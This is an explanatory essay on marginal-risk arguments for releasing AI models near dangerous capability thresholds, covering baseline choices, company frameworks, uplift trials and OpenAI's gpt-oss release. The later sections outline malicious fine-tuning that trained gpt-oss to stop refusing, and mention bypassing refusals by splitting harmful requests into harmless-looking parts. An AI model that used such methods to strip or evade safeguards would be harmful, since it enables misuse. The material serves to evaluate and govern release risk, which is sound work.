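# Marginal risk as a reason to release AI models near dangerous capability thresholds

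## What does it mean to judge an AI model by the risk it adds?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model through measures such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, restricting who gets access, and securing its files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, cites one company that promised several layers of defence as soon as a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

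The hard case is a model that tests close to such a threshold, or whose test results don't show clearly which side it falls on. The developer then has to explain why release is acceptable, and can choose from broadly three arguments.

- The model is not capable enough. OpenAI argued this, among other things, for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the same survey, note OpenAI's report that versions it had deliberately trained further for harmful use did not reach high capability thresholds.
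- The safeguards contain the danger. Several companies took this course in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards.
- The capability is already available. People can get comparable help from other models, or from search engines and textbooks, so the release changes little. This is the argument from marginal risk.

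A developer can support a claim about capability by testing its model thoroughly, and a claim about safeguards by paying people to try to break them. For a claim about availability, the developer needs evidence from outside the company about which other models exist, who can get access to them, and what those people could do without the developer's model.

How a developer releases a model also limits the arguments it can make about risk. People can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Bengio pointed out in 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, fits on a USB stick. Anyone with the weights can also train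 the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Safeguards are therefore a weak argument for an open-weight release, so the developer is left to argue that the model is not very capable or that its capabilities are already available elsewhere. This helps explain why the idea of marginal risk first took hold in the debate over open weights.

### The difference and the total

Absolute risk is the total risk of a given harm once the model is out, whatever its other causes. Marginal risk is the difference the release makes to that risk:

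marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

The baseline is the situation we compare the release with. It might be a world with only search engines, or one that already has a rival's model, and the choice can completely change the estimate of added risk.

The first term on the right-hand side is the absolute risk, which can be much larger than the marginal risk. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a serious attack at 10 per cent with the models already available, and at 10.2 per cent after one more release. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, but the absolute risk is 10.2 per cent, or about one attack a decade. Now suppose the release would raise the yearly chance of a different harm from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The marginal risk is again 0.2 points, so someone who hears only that figure can't tell the two situations apart.

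Real assessments are far less precise than this, and both terms in the subtraction tend to be rough judgements. Nuclear regulators in some countries require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set figure, but Bengio noted that this was not yet typical for general-purpose AI.

Uplift, a narrower idea that is often used in place of marginal risk, is how much better a person can do a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. To estimate risk, they also need to know how many people would attempt the task, what other obstacles those people would face (such as getting materials or laboratory skill), and how well defenders would respond. A small uplift for many attackers could add more risk than a large uplift on a task that hardly anyone attempts.

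### A six-step test for open models

In AI policy, the idea goes back to a position paper from February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many uses.) Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much open-weight models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The 25 authors came mostly from universities, with some from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, organisations with a stake in openness. The US Commerce Department was then under orders to report to the President on the benefits and risks of open models, and the authors thought the evidence was poor.

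Kapoor and colleagues mainly complained that researchers were talking past one another. On biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues had shown in 2023 that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, while Guha and colleagues had pointed out that the same information was on the public internet. Both statements can be true, but without an agreed comparison they support opposite conclusions about whether the models are dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet alone, and added that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

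The term "marginal risk" has been misunderstood. One reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan, took "marginal" to mean small and asked whether a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video of its finance chief would agree. The reply was that the word marks a comparison with closed models and with technology like the internet. The authors did not mean that the risk was low, and they agreed that developers and researchers should assess it proactively.

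To make the comparison explicit, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for each kind of misuse.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst states which misuse is at issue, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and means.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already face without open models. Disinformation, email scams and attacks on infrastructure are all older than the models.
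3. Describe the existing defences. These include technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A language model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was there before, and mail filters may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. A tool that makes sexual images of one particular person is something new, and so is a volume of abuse material that overwhelms the police.
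5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new. Defences adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models, which can for instance detect machine-written disinformation.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions: how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run, how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable flaws in software, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had used automatic tools for this long before language models, and defenders used the same tools to find and patch flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They also did not think a closed-weight model was much safer, since a developer can hardly tell a criminal looking for flaws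 from a security engineer doing the same.

Their second case was sexual imagery of real people, digitally altered without consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models. Some open models ran on an iPhone. Users could also easily get round their guardrails, whereas developers of closed-weight models could enforce theirs. There were documented victims, and they concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. They saw no good defence beyond cracking down on specially tailored models and on the distribution of the images.

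The same test gave opposite results for two harms when applied to the same class of models. A developer's claim that a release "adds little risk" is therefore not very informative unless it names the harm.

The software case also shows how quickly such a verdict can become outdated. It rested on stated assumptions, including that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents were finding previously unknown flaws in software and that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. These findings do not settle how much open-weight models in particular contribute, but they do mean that nobody should cite the 2024 verdict as current.

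### What the test found in published studies

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, spear phishing (fraudulent emails written for a particular target), disinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the studies were not necessarily flawed.

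Seven studies is a small sample. The research of early 2024 could not show whether open models added much risk or little, and people who invoke marginal risk can easily forget that this is a problem for both sides. A regulator who wants to restrict open models has to show that they add risk. A developer who wants to release a model close to a dangerous threshold is claiming that the added risk is small, and the missing evidence weakens that claim just as much.

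Hazell's spear-phishing study shows what the missing steps looked like and where people could reasonably disagree. It found that language models could help produce spear-phishing emails at scale. A reader of AI Snake Oil asked why this wasn't evidence of marginal risk. AI Snake Oil replied that Hazell had not tested whether the emails got past spam filters and other defences, or shown that an open model was worse than a closed one, which it doubted. The text of a phishing email is usually innocent, and the harm comes from a link or attachment that the model doesn't process. A model that refused to write persuasive personal emails would also have to refuse marketers.

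The reader was not convinced. A company that runs a closed service sees more than one email, since it also has the account details, the user's other requests and the behaviour of other users for comparison. Nobody is watching when someone uses an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. This seems the better argument about monitoring, though neither side had measurements. It matters when comparing an open-weight release with a closed-weight model of similar ability, because two models can score alike on a test and still differ in what a criminal can keep doing with them without getting caught.

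Kapoor and colleagues treated a finding of low marginal risk as one input to a release decision, not as a rule for making it. Their test provides no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risk, and it ignores the downsides of not releasing. It covers only known kinds of misuse, so it can't assess unforeseen dangers. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control.

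### The International AI Safety Report

Within a year the idea had official standing. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* stated in January 2025 that since May 2024 a "high-level consensus" had emerged on judging the risks of greater AI openness by marginal risk. It cited three policy reports from 2024 as evidence, by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the British think tank Demos. The people involved were fairly closely connected. Kapoor and Bommasani both belonged to the *International AI Safety Report*'s writing group, as did Elizabeth Seger of Demos, who contributed to two of the three policy reports. These connections do not make the consensus wrong, but it was an agreement about open models among people who work on them. It did not cover closed-weight releases or what a developer may do once a model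 nears a capability threshold.

The stated reason for the approach was that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk a release adds. Bengio drew the same contrast as the 2024 paper, with some further evidence. In early studies of chatbots from 2023, people with only internet access found information relevant to biological weapons about as often as people who also had an AI model. But several studies of image generators linked the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion to a significant increase in intimate imagery made without consent and in child sexual abuse material.

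In the text that declared the consensus, Bengio argued that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk to compare marginal risk with before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, they may approve one small increase after another until the total risk is unacceptable. Bengio also acknowledged that stronger defences across society could keep marginal risk low while models improved.

The 2026 edition endorses marginal risk less strongly. Bengio and colleagues no longer speak of a consensus and present marginal risk as "one approach" to open-weight models, complex in practice. They stress that estimating how a model will raise or lower risk after its release is difficult because it depends heavily on context. They repeat more plainly the warning that total risk can grow substantially even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable. They also hold that developers should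 not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, using the tests that exist for closed models and further tests that allow for malicious users who fine-tune the weights. On this view, developers could not skip the evaluation by pointing to what is available elsewhere.

The definition also changed in a smaller way, from a comparison with closed models and existing technology in 2025 to one with "existing models or other technologies" in 2026. The newer wording is broad enough to include another company's open-weight model.

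## What should a new model be compared with?

Any estimate of marginal risk starts with a choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. It helps to split some of these further, because open-weight and closed-weight competitors raise different issues.

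| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Human performance | Can the model do the task as well as a trained person? |
| No AI, only the internet and books | How much does the model help with this task at all? |
| The technology of a fixed past date | How far has the danger grown since then? |
| The developer's previous model | Does this version need more protection than the last one? |
| The best open-weight model | What could someone do with the new model that they can't do with one they can already download? |
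| The best closed-weight model | How close is the new model to the most capable one on offer anywhere? |
| The same model, offered only through a monitored service | What does publishing the weights add? |

Unlike the other baselines, human performance describes the model itself and not its effect on people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses broad equivalence to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks as one criterion for its second tier of loss-of-control risk. Such comparisons are less useful for misuse, because a model could match a virologist on a written exam and still be little help to a novice whose main difficulty is keeping cells alive. A good score against experts is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't show how much risk a release adds.

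In other fields, the natural baseline is often whatever the new system will replace. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system and must check that the change adds no risk. Williams and colleagues point to a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be globally at least as good as the existing state of the art. If the old train leaves service when the new one arrives, this rule keeps the total risk from rising. A company that retires its old chatbot when it launches the next one is in roughly the same position, so it makes sense to compare the new model with the old one. But a new open-weight model adds to the models that people have already downloaded, which remain available.

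The best closed-weight model is the hardest baseline to use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. It also reserves the most intensive testing and monitoring for releases that exceed the closed-weight frontier. Using the frontier this way has two problems. A closed-weight model may have a dangerous ability that its developer stops most people from using, so comparing test scores can overstate how much the model already helps criminals. And because the frontier keeps rising, open-weight models could become more dangerous every year without ever exceeding it.

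### Before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, and their example is a world with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. If a company reports "no significant uplift" without specifying its baseline, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or merely no worse than models already available.

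Alaga and Chen mainly worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each released model then becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can more easily add up in the way Bengio warned of.

Calling 2023 technology "pre-AI" is ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline includes a capable chatbot unless the developer explicitly excludes it. A 2021 baseline avoids this problem because it predates ChatGPT. The two-year difference may not matter much for biology, since early studies found little benefit from the chatbots of 2023 over the internet alone, but it matters a lot more for writing software.

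The term "marginal risk" also causes confusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments". Static standards are thresholds that a developer fixes at one date, such as 2023, and never adjusts. Marginal risk assessments consider what a model adds to what is already possible in the wider world. Alaga and Chen would call both marginal, with different baselines. So a company that says it has adopted marginal risk may specifically mean that it now includes other companies' models in its baseline.

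*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that the relevant baseline was unclear for many AI risks. It could exclude current AI systems, include only those of the company's competitors, or include the company's own as well. A developer that includes its own earlier releases can ignore risk that it created. The same paper asks whether a developer may also count models that it expects competitors to release. If every developer did, each could act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

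### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 2 per cent of novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 5 per cent succeed with the best available open-weight model, and 6 per cent succeed with a new open-weight model that a developer wants to release.

Added by the new model, pre-AI baseline: 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points

Added by the new model, post-AI baseline: 6 − 5 = 1 percentage point

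The other 3 points come from the model that is already out. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds more than 2 points. With the same test results, the new model needs those safeguards if it is measured against the pre-AI baseline but not if it is measured against the post-AI baseline.

The post-AI result also depends on who releases first. If the new model had come out before its rival, it would have added 4 points on either baseline. The rival would then have added nothing, assuming a novice who has the better tool gains nothing from the worse one. A developer can therefore lower its own post-AI figure by waiting for someone else to release first.

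How the developer expresses the increase also matters. The new model triples the success rate compared with no AI, and raises it by a fifth compared with the existing open-weight model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, tripling a 2 per cent chance of success is much more alarming than tripling a one-in-a-million chance.

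Finally, suppose the developer could offer the new model only through a monitored service, where refusals and account bans would hold the success rate to 3 per cent. Publishing the weights instead would add 3 points if novices who were refused gave up, but only 1 point if they switched to the existing open-weight model, which would give them a 5 per cent success rate. The increase depends on whether they know about that model and manage to run it.

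### Baseline dates in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, uses past years as baselines. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if, among other conditions, the harm is "net new". This means that the harm cannot currently be caused at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing tools. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares the model's effect with what its researchers could do in 2024.

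The High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify a baseline date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One could read this as a moving baseline, since a bottleneck that another company's model has already removed no longer exists.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps the 2021 baseline for the second of its three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. For the lowest tier, OpenAI compares the model with publicly available information or search engines and gives no date. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the older *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

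Other companies have made different choices:

- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. That describes the company's practice in mid-2025, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.
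- Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, and explicitly includes current open-weight models. This is a post-AI baseline, and it moves whenever someone publishes a better model.
- Amazon looks for material uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". An open-weight model might well be an existing tool, so this could be either kind of baseline.
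- Meta, like OpenAI, looks for "net new" outcomes. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools.

Meta and OpenAI thus use "net new" with opposite baselines, even though OpenAI notes that Meta's policy partly informed its own criteria. In the worked example, OpenAI's definition would count the 4 points, while Meta's would count only the 1.

Even a company that compares new models against a fixed date may consider its competitors' models later in the process. OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology. If it has, a group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering "the baseline risk from other deployments". They review other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.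 Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly used a fixed date for the first assessment and allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards in light of what competitors did.

A company can use one baseline to classify a model and another to decide how to protect it without contradicting itself. But a date in the definition of a threshold is then only weak evidence about the final decision. Outsiders would need to know which baseline the company used at each step.

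### How a study builds in its baseline

In an uplift trial, the baseline is the control group (the people who don't get the new model). The trial measures uplift against a pre-AI baseline if the control group has the internet but no chatbot, and against a post-AI baseline if it has the best existing open-weight model. A trial with three groups (internet only, existing model, new model) would give both figures, and someone would need such a trial to fill in the numbers in the worked example.

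A control group without chatbots only approximates the world of 2021, because researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was then. Today's web contains pages written by chatbots, and search engines answer questions with AI summaries, which researchers have to block or accept.

Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices did practical biology in a laboratory, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five, which is far too few to tell whether the models helped.

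The researchers also estimated the effect on individual tasks, where there were more successes to count. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models reducing success by about a quarter, more than doubling it, or having no effect. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less trust than one planned before the researchers saw the data.

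This trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, and it provides little evidence about the more capable models released since. No group in the trial used an earlier or rival model, so developers can't use it to show that a new release adds little to what other models already provide.

That last claim would be very expensive to test. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs this many people in each group:

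n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For the 4-point difference in the worked example (2 against 6 per cent), n is about 370. For the 1-point difference (5 against 6 per cent), it is more than 8,000. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. A developer that relies on a post-AI baseline is claiming that a difference is small, and small differences are the hardest to measure in a trial. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference between the two models, even if the new model were worse by well over 1 point. This is presumably one reason developers compare models on written tests, which are cheap to repeat thousands of times but only indirectly related to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

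Risk models, in which analysts estimate the likelihood of each step of an attack, also include a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk in the absence of language models. Analysts estimate every parameter of the scenario for that case, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and have at least one expert in the field review it. They then estimate how much risk language models add. Historical records are a good guide to this pre-AI baseline as long as the attacks in them happened without AI. The baseline will get harder to estimate as more criminals use AI and the records no longer show what they could have done without it. The method also has to treat loss of control differently, because there is no pre-AI baseline for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

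### The case for each baseline

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that it describes the choice the developer faces. If 1,000 novices attempted the task in the worked example, 20 would succeed with neither model, 50 with the existing model and 60 with the new one. The developer can prevent 10 successes by withholding the new model, but it can't prevent the 30 caused by the existing model, which it doesn't control. A developer that counted all 40 against its release would overstate what withholding the model could achieve, and might give up large benefits for a small gain in safety.

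The Frontier Model Forum adds practical objections to fixed dates. A developer that never adjusts its standard could fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain that standard without common standards across the industry or between countries. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum represents companies that benefit from flexibility, but its point about changing threats is a good one. For instance, if governments got much better at screening orders for dangerous DNA, the same 4 points of uplift in the laboratory would lead to fewer attacks.

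The case for a pre-AI baseline is that it counts most or all of the harm. The 60 successes are just as harmful if two developers share responsibility for them. Under a post-AI baseline, the developer of the new model counts only 10 of them and leaves out 30 that another model had already made possible. People deciding how many vaccines to stockpile, or how strictly to screen DNA orders, need to count those 30. A pre-AI baseline is also the same for every developer, so outsiders can compare companies' results, and the least careful company can't change it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that, with marginal assessments, irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone.

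Both arguments seem largely right, because they are about different decisions. The post-AI figure is relevant for predicting what a single release will change, provided the developer can show that the same people have access to the alternative. It is a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model with a dangerous ability still has it after a competitor's model acquires it too.

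When a developer chooses its baseline also matters, because a developer that waits for its test results can pick whichever baseline its model passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management standards usually have an organisation set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and evaluate the risk against them later.

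## How did OpenAI justify releasing gpt-oss in 2025?

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight language models that OpenAI published on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed-weight models, in general ability.

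*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. On 17 July, OpenAI published the safety documentation for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. It could not monitor or cut off users of gpt-oss as it could with ChatGPT Agent.

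OpenAI therefore needed a case for release that did not depend on safeguards. It made two claims:

- Even if a capable attacker trained gpt-oss-120b further for harm, it would stay below High capability in biology and cybersecurity.
- Releasing it would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology, because on most tests another open model scored about as well.

The claim about High capability is about what the model can do, regardless of what other models can do. OpenAI's definition of High in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so rival models from 2025 don't affect the result. The claim about open models is a marginal risk argument, which uses a baseline that includes existing AI models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers explained that they gave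 the difference from existing technology more weight than in earlier releases because so little can be done about an open-weight model after its release.

OpenAI presented the comparison with open models as an extra check on a model it had already judged to be below its threshold. It did not argue that releasing a model above the threshold would be acceptable if rivals had one too, so gpt-oss is a weak precedent for that argument.

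OpenAI also described benefits, suggesting that open models could be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy matter. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, then one of the company's strongest models, on a test of health conversations. OpenAI did not publicly weigh these benefits against the risks.

### Training the model for harm

Wallace and colleagues proposed estimating the possible harm from an open-weight model through malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible and then tests it. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had instead reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that an attacker would modify the model after its release.

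OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it further on biology problems, and gave another computer tools and trained it on hacking puzzles. The paper only outlines this training, and OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from High capability in that area and doubted that a little more training would change this.

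Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data, has good training infrastructure and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, though the budget alone might not rule that out. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, which would cost about $4.2 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for such a run, and would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

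This attacker is also not the novice in OpenAI's definition of High. Either the machine learning expert knows little biology, or one person trains the model and someone else uses it. The second is plausible with open weights because people can share modified copies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model at great expense for legitimate reasons and then publishes the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than its assumed attacker.

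For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed-weight model, o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

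### The results in biology

OpenAI relied mainly on four written tests of its own or adapted from others:

- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and an AI model grades them against a rubric. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work.
- Tacit Knowledge, also made with Gryphon, is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn from colleagues or through practice.
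- ProtocolQA asks the model to find and fix mistakes in published laboratory procedures.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same for 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that were not online. OpenAI introduced it in this assessment.

The percentages below are from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial summary that transcribes the scores from Wallace and colleagues' bar charts. The expert scores are OpenAI's own.

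| Test | Experts | gpt-oss after MFT | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63 or 80 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

The sources disagree about the Tacit Knowledge results. In the transcription, o3 is about a point ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card, but Wallace and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was a point better. A point either way doesn't affect the argument, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

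gpt-oss answered questions about as well as o3 but was clearly worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, trailing by 11 points on ProtocolQA. Both models scored far above the experts on long answers and below them on both troubleshooting tests.

The comparison with open models is more mixed. On Gryphon Free Response, two rivals scored higher than gpt-oss without being fine-tuned for the purpose, though Wallace and colleagues considered all the differences on that test to be within noise. Kimi K2 was comparable to gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 was slightly worse on ProtocolQA. gpt-oss had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where it did significantly better than every open rival both before and after malicious fine-tuning.

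OpenAI also commissioned tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. The tests covered work with human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. Wallace and colleagues reported that, on average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

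The scores that Papernotes transcribes fit this range on three of the tests, where gpt-oss led by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points, but it trailed by 8.4 on virology. If those figures are right, its average lead over the four tests was only about 1 point, which would support OpenAI's claim of a small difference more strongly than the paper does. The comparison is unreliable in any case, because "DeepSeek R1 with browsing" was Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that its maker had implied was built on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI acknowledged that the browsing setup added some uncertainty.

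Besides running these tests, SecureBio set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1, but below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

### The results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 easier challenges and tested it on professional ones, giving it 12 attempts at each and counting a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on this measure.

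More training helped very little, and none of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried raised the score by more than 4 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or using tools badly, rather than ignorance of hacking.

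The harder tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. Every model scored 0 per cent without hints. OpenAI's two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI stated in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with them. The researchers expected a human professional to be able to solve all five.

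These results support the claim that gpt-oss was below High in cybersecurity as of August 2025, but they don't measure its marginal risk compared with other open models. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, and a test on which every model scores zero couldn't have shown a difference between models anyway. OpenAI's claim about not advancing the open frontier covered only biology.

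### Was the model really below High?

The evidence depends heavily on o3. If o3 was safely below High in biology and gpt-oss was no better, then gpt-oss was below High too. But METR described o3 as close to the threshold, and pointed out that it had scored above expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four established biology tests. o3 fell short of the experts on the fourth, ProtocolQA, and on the new TroubleshootingBench.

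Whether a model has "reached expert level" depends on which expert baseline is used. On the Tacit Knowledge test, OpenAI gives a score of 63 per cent for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80 per cent for the answers that experts most often agreed on. o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss both score between the two, so they pass the first baseline but not the second. To judge whether they reached expert level, a reader would need to know which baseline OpenAI chose, and preferably that it chose before seeing the results.

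One of METR's most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI state clear criteria for High capability and justify them. In the published paper, OpenAI referred to a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the matter again, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what those thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

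Developers have good reasons to use some judgement when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Tests go out of date, a model may recognise questions from its training data, and a developer that mechanically followed a fixed score could ignore strong evidence of danger. But outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold when only the developer knows where the threshold is. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold. The published scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't give outsiders enough information to reach it themselves.

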